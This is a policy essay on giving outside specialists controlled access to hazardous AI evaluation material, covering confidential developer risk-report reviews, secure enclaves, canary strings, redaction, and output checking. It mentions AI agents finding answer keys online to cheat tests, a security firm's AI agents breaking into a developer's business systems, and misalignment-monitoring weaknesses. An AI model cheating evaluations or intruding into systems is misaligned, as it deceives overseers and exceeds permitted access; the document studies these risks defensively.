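A developer can also let a few outsiders read its confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic did this with METR in the autumn of 2026.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, using only the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to be more dangerous. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

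Anthropic could have redacted any part of this review or vetoed it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. But a veto can distort the public record without affecting any published review. If a developer blocks critical reviews and allows favourable ones, the public sees only the favourable ones and doesn't know the others exist.

The terms of METR's next assessment, published in November, addressed part of this problem. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

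METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Its estimate from one benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Such information is a kind of knowledge hazard if faster AI development is dangerous, but it is also a trade secret, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more in the decision to redact it.

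METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such disclosures give the public a rough idea of how much they must take on trust. That was a lot in this case, but much less for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers. In that report, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

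One small discrepancy shows the value of having someone read the private version. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

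The main drawback is that nobody else can check the reasoning. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders merely to verify companies' claims, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine.

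This objection is strongest when experts disagree about method. It matters less when a reader has a narrow question with a fairly clear answer, such as whether an answer key contains the right figure. A developer can therefore weaken the objection by keeping only the dangerous details secret and publishing its methods, the questions it asked the readers, and a general description of its grading rules.

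### Choosing readers for the example package

The university team could copy METR's approach on a smaller scale. Most of the package is harmless, so six team members could read the unmarked questions and transcripts after ordinary enclave vetting. A few specialists would read the dangerous parts and vouch for them.

One specialist would keep the risk of a leak lowest but might miss errors. Suppose a specialist has a 70% chance of spotting any given error. If specialists make independent mistakes, two would catch 91% of the errors and three would catch about 97%. The second reader adds 21 percentage points and the third only 6, while each adds about half a point to the risk of a leak if *p* is 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative too, but each extra reader will generally find fewer new errors. People with the same training often miss the same errors, so two specialists from different backgrounds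 may catch more than three from one laboratory.

Starting with two readers seems reasonable. The designer must also decide whether the same two should read everything dangerous. If one pair reads the answers and another reads the threat model, the chance of some leak rises from about 1% to 2%, but the chance that both parts leak falls to about 0.01%. Splitting the work makes sense if each part is harmless without the other. In the example package, one pair should read both parts, because each is dangerous by itself and a reader can't tell whether the questions cover the threat model without seeing both.

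| Material | Who should read it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked questions and transcripts | Six members of the university team | More readers find more faults, and the content adds little danger |
| Biological measurements | Analysts, through programs; one specialist for odd records | Statistical checks rarely need a person to see a record |
| Thirty dangerous answers, ten transcripts and the threat model | The same two specialists | The checks need expert judgement, and the parts need comparing |
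| Scores on 20 topics | The two specialists first, then the team if they see no attention hazard | The team needs the scores to judge the developer's conclusion |

The university team should nominate the specialists, because a developer that picks its own checkers can choose friendly ones. The developer could object to a nominee on security grounds, and someone acceptable to both sides would settle any dispute. The university or an independent fund should pay the specialists. Ideally, the specialists should already have worked on similar material, for the same reason that the biodefence scientist is a safer choice than the doctoral student.

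The developer should be able to remove hazardous details from the two specialists' report but not change or block their verdict. The specialists should be free to disclose, as METR did, whether the developer removed anything and how much their conclusions depended on it. If they disagree about one of the thirty answers, a third specialist could read only that answer.

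## Controls on the room and the dataset

The developer can now let in six members of the university team for the harmless material and two outside specialists for the dangerous parts. It still has to decide where they will read the material and whether to alter any of it first. In the Five Safes, these decisions come under safe settings and safe data.

The table judges each setting control twice, because most of them do well against a thief and badly against a good memory.

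| Control | What it does in a privacy enclave | Against copying and theft | Against a reader's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room | Keeps out onlookers, phones and cameras | Works | Protects nothing |
| Blocked downloads and copying | Keeps files inside | Works | Protects nothing |
| Session recording | Shows staff what a user did on screen | Works in part | Protects nothing |
| Access logs | Show who opened which records, and when | Work in part | Protect nothing |
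| Rate limits | Stop a user from taking a lot of data at once | Work | Work in part |
| Watermarks | Help staff trace a leaked copy | Work in part | Protect nothing |
| Decoy records | Raise an alarm when someone opens them | Work in part | Protect nothing |

### A break-in through the business software

Theft by outsiders is a real danger for AI developers. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers look for and report weaknesses. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about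 Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said it had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. The company said Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

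Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and didn't disclose everything it had done, while Cathedral says it kept its access to the minimum. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the software company Cognition, reviewed the draft report and thought the problems were significant. He said outside applications connected to company systems are a common risk, but Anthropic could have managed it better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Earlier in the year, unauthorised people also gained access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model, as Tom's Hardware reported in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

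Nothing suggests that Cathedral saw hazardous evaluation content. But such content tends to end up in meeting transcripts and chat messages when staff discuss their work. A developer could keep its threat model on a well-guarded server and still have the main points leak because two employees had summarised them on Slack. The enclave's rules should therefore cover conversations as well as files. The two specialists should discuss the dangerous answers only in the reading room, with no software transcribing what they say.

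### Rooms, recordings and logs

A locked room protects much better against hackers if its computer has no network connection. Cathedral's agents could not have reached such a computer through the sales software. But neither the room nor a guard who searches bags can stop a reader from memorizing the content. At Landauer's rate, she could learn all thirty dangerous answers in two and a half hours.

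Blocking downloads and internet access also keeps test questions out of AI training data. Most leaks of this kind would probably be innocent. For example, a reviewer who doubts an answer might paste the question into a commercial chatbot to check it, and the chatbot's owner might later train on the conversation.

Recording a specialist as she works through the answer key creates another copy of the key. The video also shows which answers she spent longest on, so a developer with access to it could learn her criticisms before she writes them down. If the operator records sessions, someone independent of the developer should hold the videos and protect them as carefully as the key. With only two readers, it may be simpler to have a supervisor in the room instead, seated where he can see the reader's hands but not her screen.

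An access log provides much of the same evidence without the extra copy. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend logs with cryptographic signatures, which make the entries hard to alter later. If one of the dangerous answers turns up on a web forum, the log might show that only five of the fifty people with some access to the package ever opened that answer. It can't show which of them leaked it, but it is the best record anyone will have of what each reader could have learned.

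Software can monitor a log for odd behaviour, such as a surge of downloads in the week before someone leaves her job. Bloomfield and colleagues note that it can do this without reading the content, but needs a good picture of normal use to avoid false alarms. Two specialists reading for a week won't generate enough data for that. Systems that recognise users by how they type and move the cursor have the same problem, because they need months of data on each person. With so few readers, it would be more useful to give each one a hardware key, a small device needed to log in, and have someone check the log every evening.

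### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much a user can open in a given time. If the developer allows each team member 40 transcripts a day, a thief with one member's password can open at most 2% of the 2,000 transcripts before the evening check.

A limit on how much a specialist sees can also limit what she remembers. But all thirty dangerous answers together are shorter than one transcript, so a limit measured in pages or characters would let them through. The operator would have to count the dangerous answers separately and release each one only after the specialist had finished with the one before. That would help if she withdrew halfway or began to behave suspiciously, but she would still see all thirty if she finished the job.

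### Watermarks, decoys and canaries

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a copy. The operator could vary the spacing or the choice of synonyms on each reader's screen, so that a leaked photograph could be traced to that reader's account. Bloomfield and colleagues say that watermarks are hard to preserve through editing, and want methods that make it difficult to erase one or to plant one as a false flag. A reader who retells the content in her own words removes the watermark, even unintentionally. The operator could vary the facts instead, and those changes would survive retelling, but the specialists would then be checking an answer key that contains deliberate mistakes.

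Decoys are fake records that no honest user should need, such as a folder labelled "full answer key" that nobody has been told to open. Opening one suggests an intruder or a snooping employee. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest making biological decoys realistic but subtly impossible, such as a protein that could never fold, and warn that real researchers must not use them by accident. A decoy won't catch an authorised reader who goes straight to the real answers.

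Fake answers can also help measure how well specialists catch errors, provided the specialists know that the key contains some. If a neutral person plants five and a specialist finds four, the university team can roughly estimate what share of the developer's own errors she is likely to catch.

Test designers detect contamination with a different kind of planted text called a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that they put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on one of those files. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, attaches a canary to every item in its private set and looks for near matches as well as exact ones. But its public files contain the same string, so a model that reproduces it may not have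 been trained on the private items. Using a separate string for each set would remove most of the doubt.

Canaries are easy to add but uncommon. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that four widely used tests (ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU) have none, so evidence that models trained on them has to be indirect. Questions that appeared only once or twice in a model's training data are also hard to detect. The paper cites a method that looks for signs of this exposure in a model's internal activity. On a scale where guessing scores 50, the method scored 54.0 for items that appeared once and 51.9 for items that appeared twice.

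A canary in the answer key can also expose cheating during a test. An AI agent with internet access may find the answers online while it works, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends planting canaries in the answer key so that testers can tell afterwards whether it did. For the example package, keeping the questions in the enclave is the main protection, and canaries are a backup in case a file leaks.

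### Anonymising content that describes nobody

The usual treatments for safe data are to remove names, make values coarser and check that no record stands out. Here are five invented patients:

| Name | Age | Town | Age band | County | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34 | Exeter | 30–39 | Devon | Asthma |
| Ben | 37 | Plymouth | 30–39 | Devon | Diabetes |
| Cara | 52 | Truro | 50–59 | Cornwall | Depression |
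| Dev | 55 | Falmouth | 50–59 | Cornwall | Asthma |
| Eve | 58 | Penzance | 50–59 | Cornwall | Diabetes |

If the operator deleted only the names, a neighbour who knew that Cara was 52 and lived in Truro could find her row and read her diagnosis. The operator therefore deletes the first three columns and releases the last three. The neighbour now finds three rows that fit Cara, each with a different diagnosis.

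A table is *k*-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details with at least *k* − 1 other records. The smallest group in this example is the two patients from Devon, so the released table is 2-anonymous. A higher *k* usually gives better protection, though not always. If all three patients from Cornwall had depression, the neighbour would know Cara's diagnosis without finding her row.

The same test gives an absurd result for the answer key. The key has 300 rows, with columns for the question, the answer and the grading rule. None of these columns describes a person, so all 300 rows share the same empty set of identifying details, and the key is 300-anonymous without any changes. That would be an excellent score for a health survey, but it does not make the answers any less dangerous. Removing names or grouping ages into bands would not help, because the key has no names or ages.

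Some evaluation files do describe people. Trials that compare novices with and without AI keep records on the participants, and those records need ordinary privacy protection. The developer should also remove the names of the specialists who wrote the answer key, because a spy could use the names to decide whom to approach.

### Redaction

The operator can redact the dangerous details, which is the closest equivalent to removing names. This works well for readers who don't need those details, such as the statistician, but not for the specialists, who have to check them.

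Redaction also protects less when the reader knows the subject. If the oven temperature is missing from a bread recipe, a baker will easily fill it in, though a child may not be able to. The gaps can also reveal information, since a blank three characters long is probably a number, and black bars show an attacker which sentences matter. To reduce these clues, the operator can make every blank the same length and also remove some harmless passages.

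Before releasing a redacted page, the developer should test whether anyone could reconstruct the missing text. It could give the page to a capable AI model running offline inside the enclave and ask one of the specialists to compare the model's guesses with the original. If the guesses are accurate, an attacker with a similar model could probably reconstruct the text too. Inaccurate guesses are less conclusive, because the model may have performed below its ability or a later model may do better.

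### Splitting the material

Another approach is to divide the material so that no reader sees all of it. This is easy when people already have separate jobs. In Zhang and colleagues' study of biology novices, the researchers who collected the data couldn't see any of the unpublished answers, and got no results until they had finished. This was meant to protect the integrity of the study, but a developer could use the same arrangement to keep hazardous answers from staff who only recruit participants and run the sessions.

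A single procedure is harder to split. Suppose a dangerous answer has six steps, and each of three readers sees two of them. Each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking her part.

- If an attacker needs all six steps, all three readers must leak. The chance is about one in 8 million.
- If he can work out any two missing steps himself, two leaks are enough. The chance is about one in 13,000.
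- If he can work out any four, one leak is enough. The chance is about one in 67, the same as if every reader had seen the whole answer.

The developer can't know which of these cases applies, because that depends on the attacker's skill and on what is already public. Splitting also weakens the check, because none of the three readers could say whether the six steps would work together, which may be the main thing the university team wants to know. This is another reason to let the same two specialists read everything dangerous in the example package.

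Companies that make DNA face a similar problem, because a customer could order pieces of a dangerous gene separately and join them later. Wittmann and colleagues tested whether four screening tools could detect pieces of AI-redesigned sequences. Two unmodified tools reliably detected even short pieces, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than the originals. But a very short piece may also occur in harmless DNA, so screeners would probably need to consider other evidence, such as the customer's other orders.

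An operator that splits an evaluation should likewise check the access log before giving a reader another piece, to see what she and her close colleagues have already seen, and ask a specialist what the pieces would reveal together. This won't prevent two readers from meeting privately and sharing what they have seen, but it will stop the operator from giving someone the whole answer through a series of requests that each look harmless.

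### Harmless substitutes

The developer can also replace a dangerous item with a proxy, a harmless item that tests a similar ability. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used proxies to follow up on the weakness Microsoft's scientists had found in DNA screening. The earlier study had used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software might miss them. It didn't test any of the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knew whether they would still work.

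Ikonomova and colleagues did the experiment with safe proteins instead. The AI tools could produce new versions with predicted structures similar to the originals, but these did not necessarily keep their biological activity. The researchers concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped detection. They also found that testing the designs took a lot of time, skill and resources. They offered their test proteins as a benchmark, which would have been much harder to justify with dangerous ones.

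This is reassuring evidence about the tools Wittmann and colleagues tested, but a revised abstract of the study limits the conclusion to models in common use in early 2024. They expect screening that relies on similarity to known sequences to become less effective as design tools improve.

A proxy can't show by itself that the dangerous item would behave the same way. If dangerous proteins tolerated redesign better than the safe ones did, the experiment would understate the risk. Proxies reduce the number of people who need to see the dangerous item, but at least one expert still has to know both it and the proxy well enough to judge how closely they match.

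The problem extends beyond biology. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that tests of dangerous capabilities generally rely on proxy tasks, and that it is hard to tell from them whether a model has definitely reached a threshold, partly because thresholds can be abstract.

A harmless question also can't show whether a model would refuse a dangerous one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) estimated models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry from about 400 multiple-choice questions so mild that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance with dangerous requests, the paper used an open-ended version. GPT-4o complied with about half of these requests, and three other models of the time with 10–15%. The Boston laboratory trial has a related limit. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without their safety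 classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous exchanges, so the trial measured how much the models could help but not whether the filters would have blocked that help.

### Arrangements for the example package

The developer could give the university team clearly labeled proxy questions about a harmless subject in place of the thirty dangerous ones. The team could then see how the test worked, while the two specialists judged whether the proxies were a fair match.

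| Item | Where people would work on it | What the developer would change first |
|---|---|---|
| Biological measurements | An online data enclave with blocked downloads, rate limits and decoys | Nothing, if no small group of records is dangerous |
| Unmarked questions and transcripts | An online data enclave with no internet access, plus logs and canaries | Add the thirty labelled proxies |
| Thirty dangerous answers and ten transcripts | An offline computer in a supervised room | Remove the names of the authors and testers |
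| Threat model | The same supervised room | Nothing for the specialists; remove the two dangerous sentences for the team, if nobody can guess them |
| Scores on 20 topics | The supervised room until the specialists have checked them | Nothing before that check |

The developer should apply the same controls to its own staff, and should move its own copies of the dangerous answers into the supervised room before asking two specialists to leave their phones outside. If 40 employees can still open the answers on their laptops, an intruder will target the laptops, just as Cathedral targeted the business software when it couldn't get in any other way.

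## Checking what leaves the enclave

In an ordinary enclave, the university team and the two specialists would have to submit their tables and text for output checking before publishing them. This check implements "safe outputs," the last of the Five Safes. In the stricter tiers that Marcotte and colleagues describe, trained staff from outside the project do the checking, using mostly arithmetic rules.

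### Small counts, dominant firms and hidden cells

The basic rule is that each published statistic must draw on a minimum number of contributors. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a sector that has only two companies. If a statistician publishes their combined turnover of £1,000,000, a company that knows its own was £400,000 can work out that its rival's was £600,000. If the total includes a third company, it can no longer work out either rival's turnover.

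Three is therefore the textbook minimum, but most organisations now use 5 or 10 to leave a margin for error (Ritchie, 2023, *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*). UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets the minimum at 10 people and applies it to text and charts as well as tables. It also bans zeros, because a zero can reveal something about everyone in a group. For example, if a table shows that nobody in a village earns more than £45,000, it reveals that every villager earns £45,000 or less.

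A total that covers enough contributors can still expose one that is much bigger than the rest. Suppose twelve firms share a market worth £100 million. Firm A sells £80 million, Firm B sells £15 million, and the other ten sell £5 million between them. Firm B can subtract its own sales from the total and learn that Firm A sells at most £85 million, about 6% above the true figure.

Ritchie gives two dominance rules to prevent this, with limits that each data owner chooses. The first blocks the total if the ten small firms' combined sales are less than, say, 10% of Firm A's, and here they are 6.25%. The second blocks it if the two largest firms have more than, say, 90% of the market. Here they have 95%, so the total fails both tests.

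Checkers also have to make sure that nobody can work out a number they have hidden. This table shows patients at three invented clinics:

| Clinic | With depression | Without depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 40 | 52 | 92 |
| Brook | hidden | 25 | 28 |
| Carr | 17 | 30 | 47 |
| Total | 60 | 107 | 167 |

Anyone can work out that the hidden number is 3 by subtracting 25 from Brook's total of 28, or by subtracting 40 and 17 from the column total of 60. The checker therefore has to use secondary suppression, which means hiding other cells to protect the first one. Hiding the 25 prevents the subtraction along the row but not the one down the column. Hiding the 17 as well doesn't help, because a reader can recover it by subtracting 30 from 47. If the checker also hides the 30, a reader can tell only that the first hidden number is between 0 and 20.

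Two results that look harmless separately can also expose someone when combined. In one of Ritchie's examples, a researcher reports that the 16 people in a village earn £49,125 on average, or £32,400 without the highest earner. The totals are £786,000 for 16 people and £486,000 for 15, so the highest earner makes £300,000. The Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), which govern a health enclave in Northern Ireland, tell researchers to compare new tables with those the enclave has already released.

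### Differential privacy

Some data holders add random noise to the figures they release. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how well the noise must hide each person. Take a dataset *D* and a copy *D′* that lacks one person's record. A method *M* of answering questions about the data meets the standard if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

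and the same is true with *D* and *D′* swapped. In words, every answer must be almost as likely without the person's record as with it, so nobody can learn much about her from the answer.

Epsilon (ε) sets how close "almost" is. If it is 0, the two probabilities must be equal, and the answers can't depend on the data. If it is 0.1, one probability can be up to 1.11 times the other, and if it is 1, up to 2.72 times. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman's record is in the file. After an answer with an epsilon of 0.1, he can be at most 52.5% sure that it is. With an epsilon of 1 he can be up to 73% sure, and with 5, more than 99%. The epsilons of separate answers add up, so ten answers at 0.1 give the same guarantee as one at 1. Ritchie doubts that users understand this "privacy budget" well.

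A common way to protect a count with an epsilon of 0.1 is to add noise that stays within 30 of zero about 95% of the time, which is enough to hide a count of 3. But suppose an analyst studying the biological measurements in the example package finds that 40,000 of the 50,000 records with a certain feature also have a dangerous trait. With the same noise, the published count would usually fall between 39,970 and 40,030. Readers would still learn that about 80% of records with the feature have the trait.

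Differential privacy has worked as intended here. It hides one person's contribution while keeping general facts accurate, and a dangerous finding is often a general fact. The operator could add enough noise to hide the 80%, but then nobody could use or check the finding. At most, the method could stop a published statistic from exposing a single unusual record.

The same difficulty affects output checking as a whole. Marcotte and colleagues define research as American federal rules do, as work meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and enclaves exist to let that kind of knowledge out.

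### An evaluation report under the same rules

Suppose the developer gives the 300 questions in the example package to a newer model, which answers 212 correctly. The university team puts the score in a report and sends it to an ordinary output checker. The score passes because the 212 right answers and 88 wrong ones are both far above the minimum of 10.

The report also contains a sentence explaining which step of a dangerous procedure usually goes wrong and how the model fixed it. That sentence passes too. UK LLC's checkers would read it, but they would be looking for small counts of people, and it mentions no people.

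The checker might even block the wrong part of the report. The package covers 20 topics with about 15 questions each, so the right and wrong answers on a topic can't both reach the minimum of 10. A checker who treated questions like people would block every topic score, including the harmless ones, while one who realised that questions aren't people would release them all, including any that pointed to a promising method of attack.

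Software could do little of the checking for hazardous evaluations. Ritchie divides requests to privacy enclaves into about 90% that are routine enough to check automatically, 9% that need some judgement and 1% that are new. But in a report on a hazardous evaluation, an expert would need to judge nearly every paragraph about the dangerous material.

Secondary suppression does carry over. Suppose the specialists decide to withhold the score on one topic, but the report gives the total of 212 and the other 19 topic scores, which add up to 198. Anyone can work out that the model got 14 out of 15 on the hidden topic. To prevent this, the developer has to hide a second topic score or the total. If the second hidden score is 3, a reader knows only that the two add up to 17, so either could be anything from 2 to 15. The developer must also watch for the same problem across documents. If one report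 gives 212 out of 300 and a later one drops the hazardous topic and gives 198 out of 285, a reader can recover the hidden score by subtraction.

### When a score is a hazard

Scores contain no instructions, but a table of them could help someone who wants an AI model's help with an attack choose a model without testing them all. A high score for an unreleased model gives him very little because he can't use the model, but a high score for one with public weights could be much more useful, because he can download it and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

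He also has to learn something from the score that he couldn't easily guess. He probably already knows which models are the most capable in general, so he would learn little from a total of 212 out of 300. A score of 14 out of 15 on a narrow topic where rival models get 3 would help him much more.

Small differences between scores are often due to chance. If a model scores 212 out of 300, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 76%, so a model that scored 205 might be just as good. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes the same point with scores of 83 and 87 out of 100.

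The conditions of a test can be more useful to an attacker than the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to say whether they tried different testing conditions and, if so, to give the results. In one of its invented examples, a model's score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when testers give it extra software, more computing time and five attempts at each question. Another gives the style of prompt that produced the best run, in which the extra correct answers were mostly in the two most worrying subjects. Such details help outsiders judge whether the testers tried hard enough, but they could also help an attacker get more out of the model.

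The case for publishing scores anyway is strong. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published scores help governments and others prepare for dangerous abilities, and that publishing them matters most for models with public weights, because releasing such a model is often irreversible. The scores most useful to a wrongdoer may therefore also be the ones the public most needs.

A sensible default is for the developer to publish the total score and say whether it crossed their danger threshold. If they do this before releasing the model, a bad score can still stop the release, and an attacker can't yet use the model. The developer should hold back a topic score only if a specialist can explain how an attacker would use that score.

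### Who reviews, and what they ask

A knowledgeable person has to read each document before it leaves, because the old rules can't detect dangerous content. The reviewer should come from outside the project, as in a privacy enclave. But she must be able to recognise a dangerous sentence, and giving her the answer key for comparison would expose one more person to the answers, so it is better to use people who have already read the material. The two specialists can review the university team's report, and a developer employee who knows the dangerous answers can review the specialists' report.

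The framework that Atanda and colleagues developed at RAND for its own biosecurity research is a good starting point for choosing which questions to ask. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a ten-question form, usually in less than half an hour. The questions cover whether the project might create or worsen an information hazard, what harm could follow, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk, and what benefits people would lose if the work stopped or the results stayed secret.

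If the project goes ahead, the researcher fills in a second form within eight weeks, or by the midpoint if that comes sooner. This form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. It covers the hazards in more detail, including how likely they are and whether anyone could detect or prevent misuse. The researcher completes both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

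The organisation's leaders use scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact to place the work in a risk group:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed as normal |
| Intermediate | Publish without the hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do not publish; share results only with people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Atanda and colleagues warn that this scoring is crude for unlikely disasters. A 1% chance and a 0.01% chance can get the same likelihood score, even though an attack that would harm a million people has 10,000 expected victims at 1% and 100 at 0.01%. They recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases.

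The framework needs two changes before a developer can use it for evaluation reports. Its forms cover a whole project, but the reviewer of a report has to consider individual passages. For each doubtful passage, the reviewer should ask what it would enable a reader to do that they couldn't do before, and whether they could easily find the same information elsewhere. The reviewer should also follow the AAIMES Network's advice to consider what people could infer from the parts that remain.

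The second change is to give the final decision to someone independent. In RAND's framework, the organisation's leaders make that decision, and a board of experts only advises them. That may be fine for a research institute considering its own work, but an AI developer in the same position would be deciding whether to publish outsiders' criticism of its own safety test.

### What STREAM allows a developer to withhold

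RAND's framework is mainly a guide to what an author should leave out, while STREAM has 28 criteria for what a report should include, such as who wrote the answer key, which safeguards were on during the test, and what score would show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders can give a report a full mark, half a mark or nothing on each criterion. The total measures how well the developer reported its test, so a report on a badly designed test can still get a high mark. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the first version of STREAM to assess three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard.

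A developer loses no marks for leaving out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer must disclose this in its report and include a statement from that party about the missing details. This is a good rule because readers learn that details are missing and that someone outside the company has seen them.

STREAM also calls for at least one sample question and answer, which the developer may heavily redact. The standard's invented sample hides the dangerous details but gives the number of missing steps and their approximate word count. A reviewer might want to remove that information too.

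RAND's framework is more cautious about sharing with governments. It allows an organisation to share hazardous results with people who need to know them, but an expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues said it is very hard to control information once a government has it. For the example package, the developer could avoid this problem by asking the two specialists for the independent statement, since they have already read the dangerous parts.

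The developer can give different readers different versions. The AAIMES Network suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer of the model. The public version can describe how the testers wrote and checked the hazardous questions, perhaps with harmless made-up examples, without including the questions themselves.

### When reviewers disagree

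Reviewers may disagree about what is dangerous. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience described the review of a report on the DNA-screening weakness that Microsoft's scientists had found. Opinions varied widely with each reviewer's tolerance for risk. He said the most cautious reviewers can have too much influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied.

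EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, asked its outside reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily, according to the company's Nick Sofroniew. The instruction may have helped, but the two groups were judging different things, so ESM3 may have been an easier case.

Ritchie gives similar advice to privacy checkers. Nobody can prove that re-identification is impossible, so he tells them to assume an output is safe and then look for a plausible chain of events that would lead to a breach. This would work well for most of an evaluation report, where anyone who wanted to remove a passage would have to write down who might use it and how. But checkers should withhold passages about the thirty dangerous answers by default, because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

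Some disputes need to be settled by someone outside the organisation. Griffiths and colleagues describe a 2011 court case over figures on late abortions. The British Department of Health had refused a freedom of information request for the figures, arguing that the numbers were so small that people might identify the women. The High Court ruled that the department should publish the figures. A developer's critics can't easily go to court over a deleted paragraph, so the access agreement should name someone to settle such disputes.

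### The readers leave too

Even a perfect review covers only documents, not what the specialists remember. Output checkers in privacy enclaves don't try to catch researchers acting in bad faith, whom Ritchie calls "bad hat" actors. He says checkers probably couldn't detect them, and relies on vetting to keep them out. A dishonest specialist would be even harder to catch, because she could submit a report that passes review and then tell someone the answers from memory.

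The review is still worth doing because honest authors make mistakes. A careless sentence in a published report could reach thousands of people, including some nobody would have approved to read it.

For the example package, the checks could work like this:

| Document | Who reviews it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics from the biological measurements | One specialist | Release them, except general findings that would help an attacker |
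| The university team's report | Both specialists | Publish it once they are sure nobody could work out the redacted parts |
| The specialists' report | A developer employee who already knows the answers | Publish the verdict and keep the technical reasons in the supervised room |
| The total score | Both specialists | Publish it with its confidence interval |
| Scores on 20 topics | Both specialists | Publish them, but if one is hazardous, hide it and a second one |

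The specialists can report a lot without revealing anything dangerous. They might write that three of the thirty answers in the key were wrong, that correcting them raises the model's score by one percentage point, and that the developer's conclusion still holds. They shouldn't say publicly which answers were wrong or what the correct answers are.

The developer might try to delay an unwelcome report by reviewing it slowly. The Honest Broker Service allows up to 20 working days to clear most final outputs, and the developer could accept the same limit. If the developer wants to cut something, it should give its reasons within that time, and the neutral person who settles disputes over the choice of specialists should decide whether to make the cut. If the developer misses the deadline, that person should review the report without waiting any longer.

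## Duties that remain after access ends

The two specialists who check the example package might finish reading it in a week, but its thirty dangerous answers could stay dangerous for 20 years. If each specialist has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in any one year, the chance of at least one leak over those 20 years is about 18%. If the specialists' promises halved the yearly chance, the total would fall to about 9.5%. Nearly all of this risk comes after the developer has closed their accounts, when it depends on what they promised and whether they keep those promises.

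### How a privacy project closes

Investigators who use dbGaP get access to the data for one year. Before the year ends, they must renew their access or submit a close-out report, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*.

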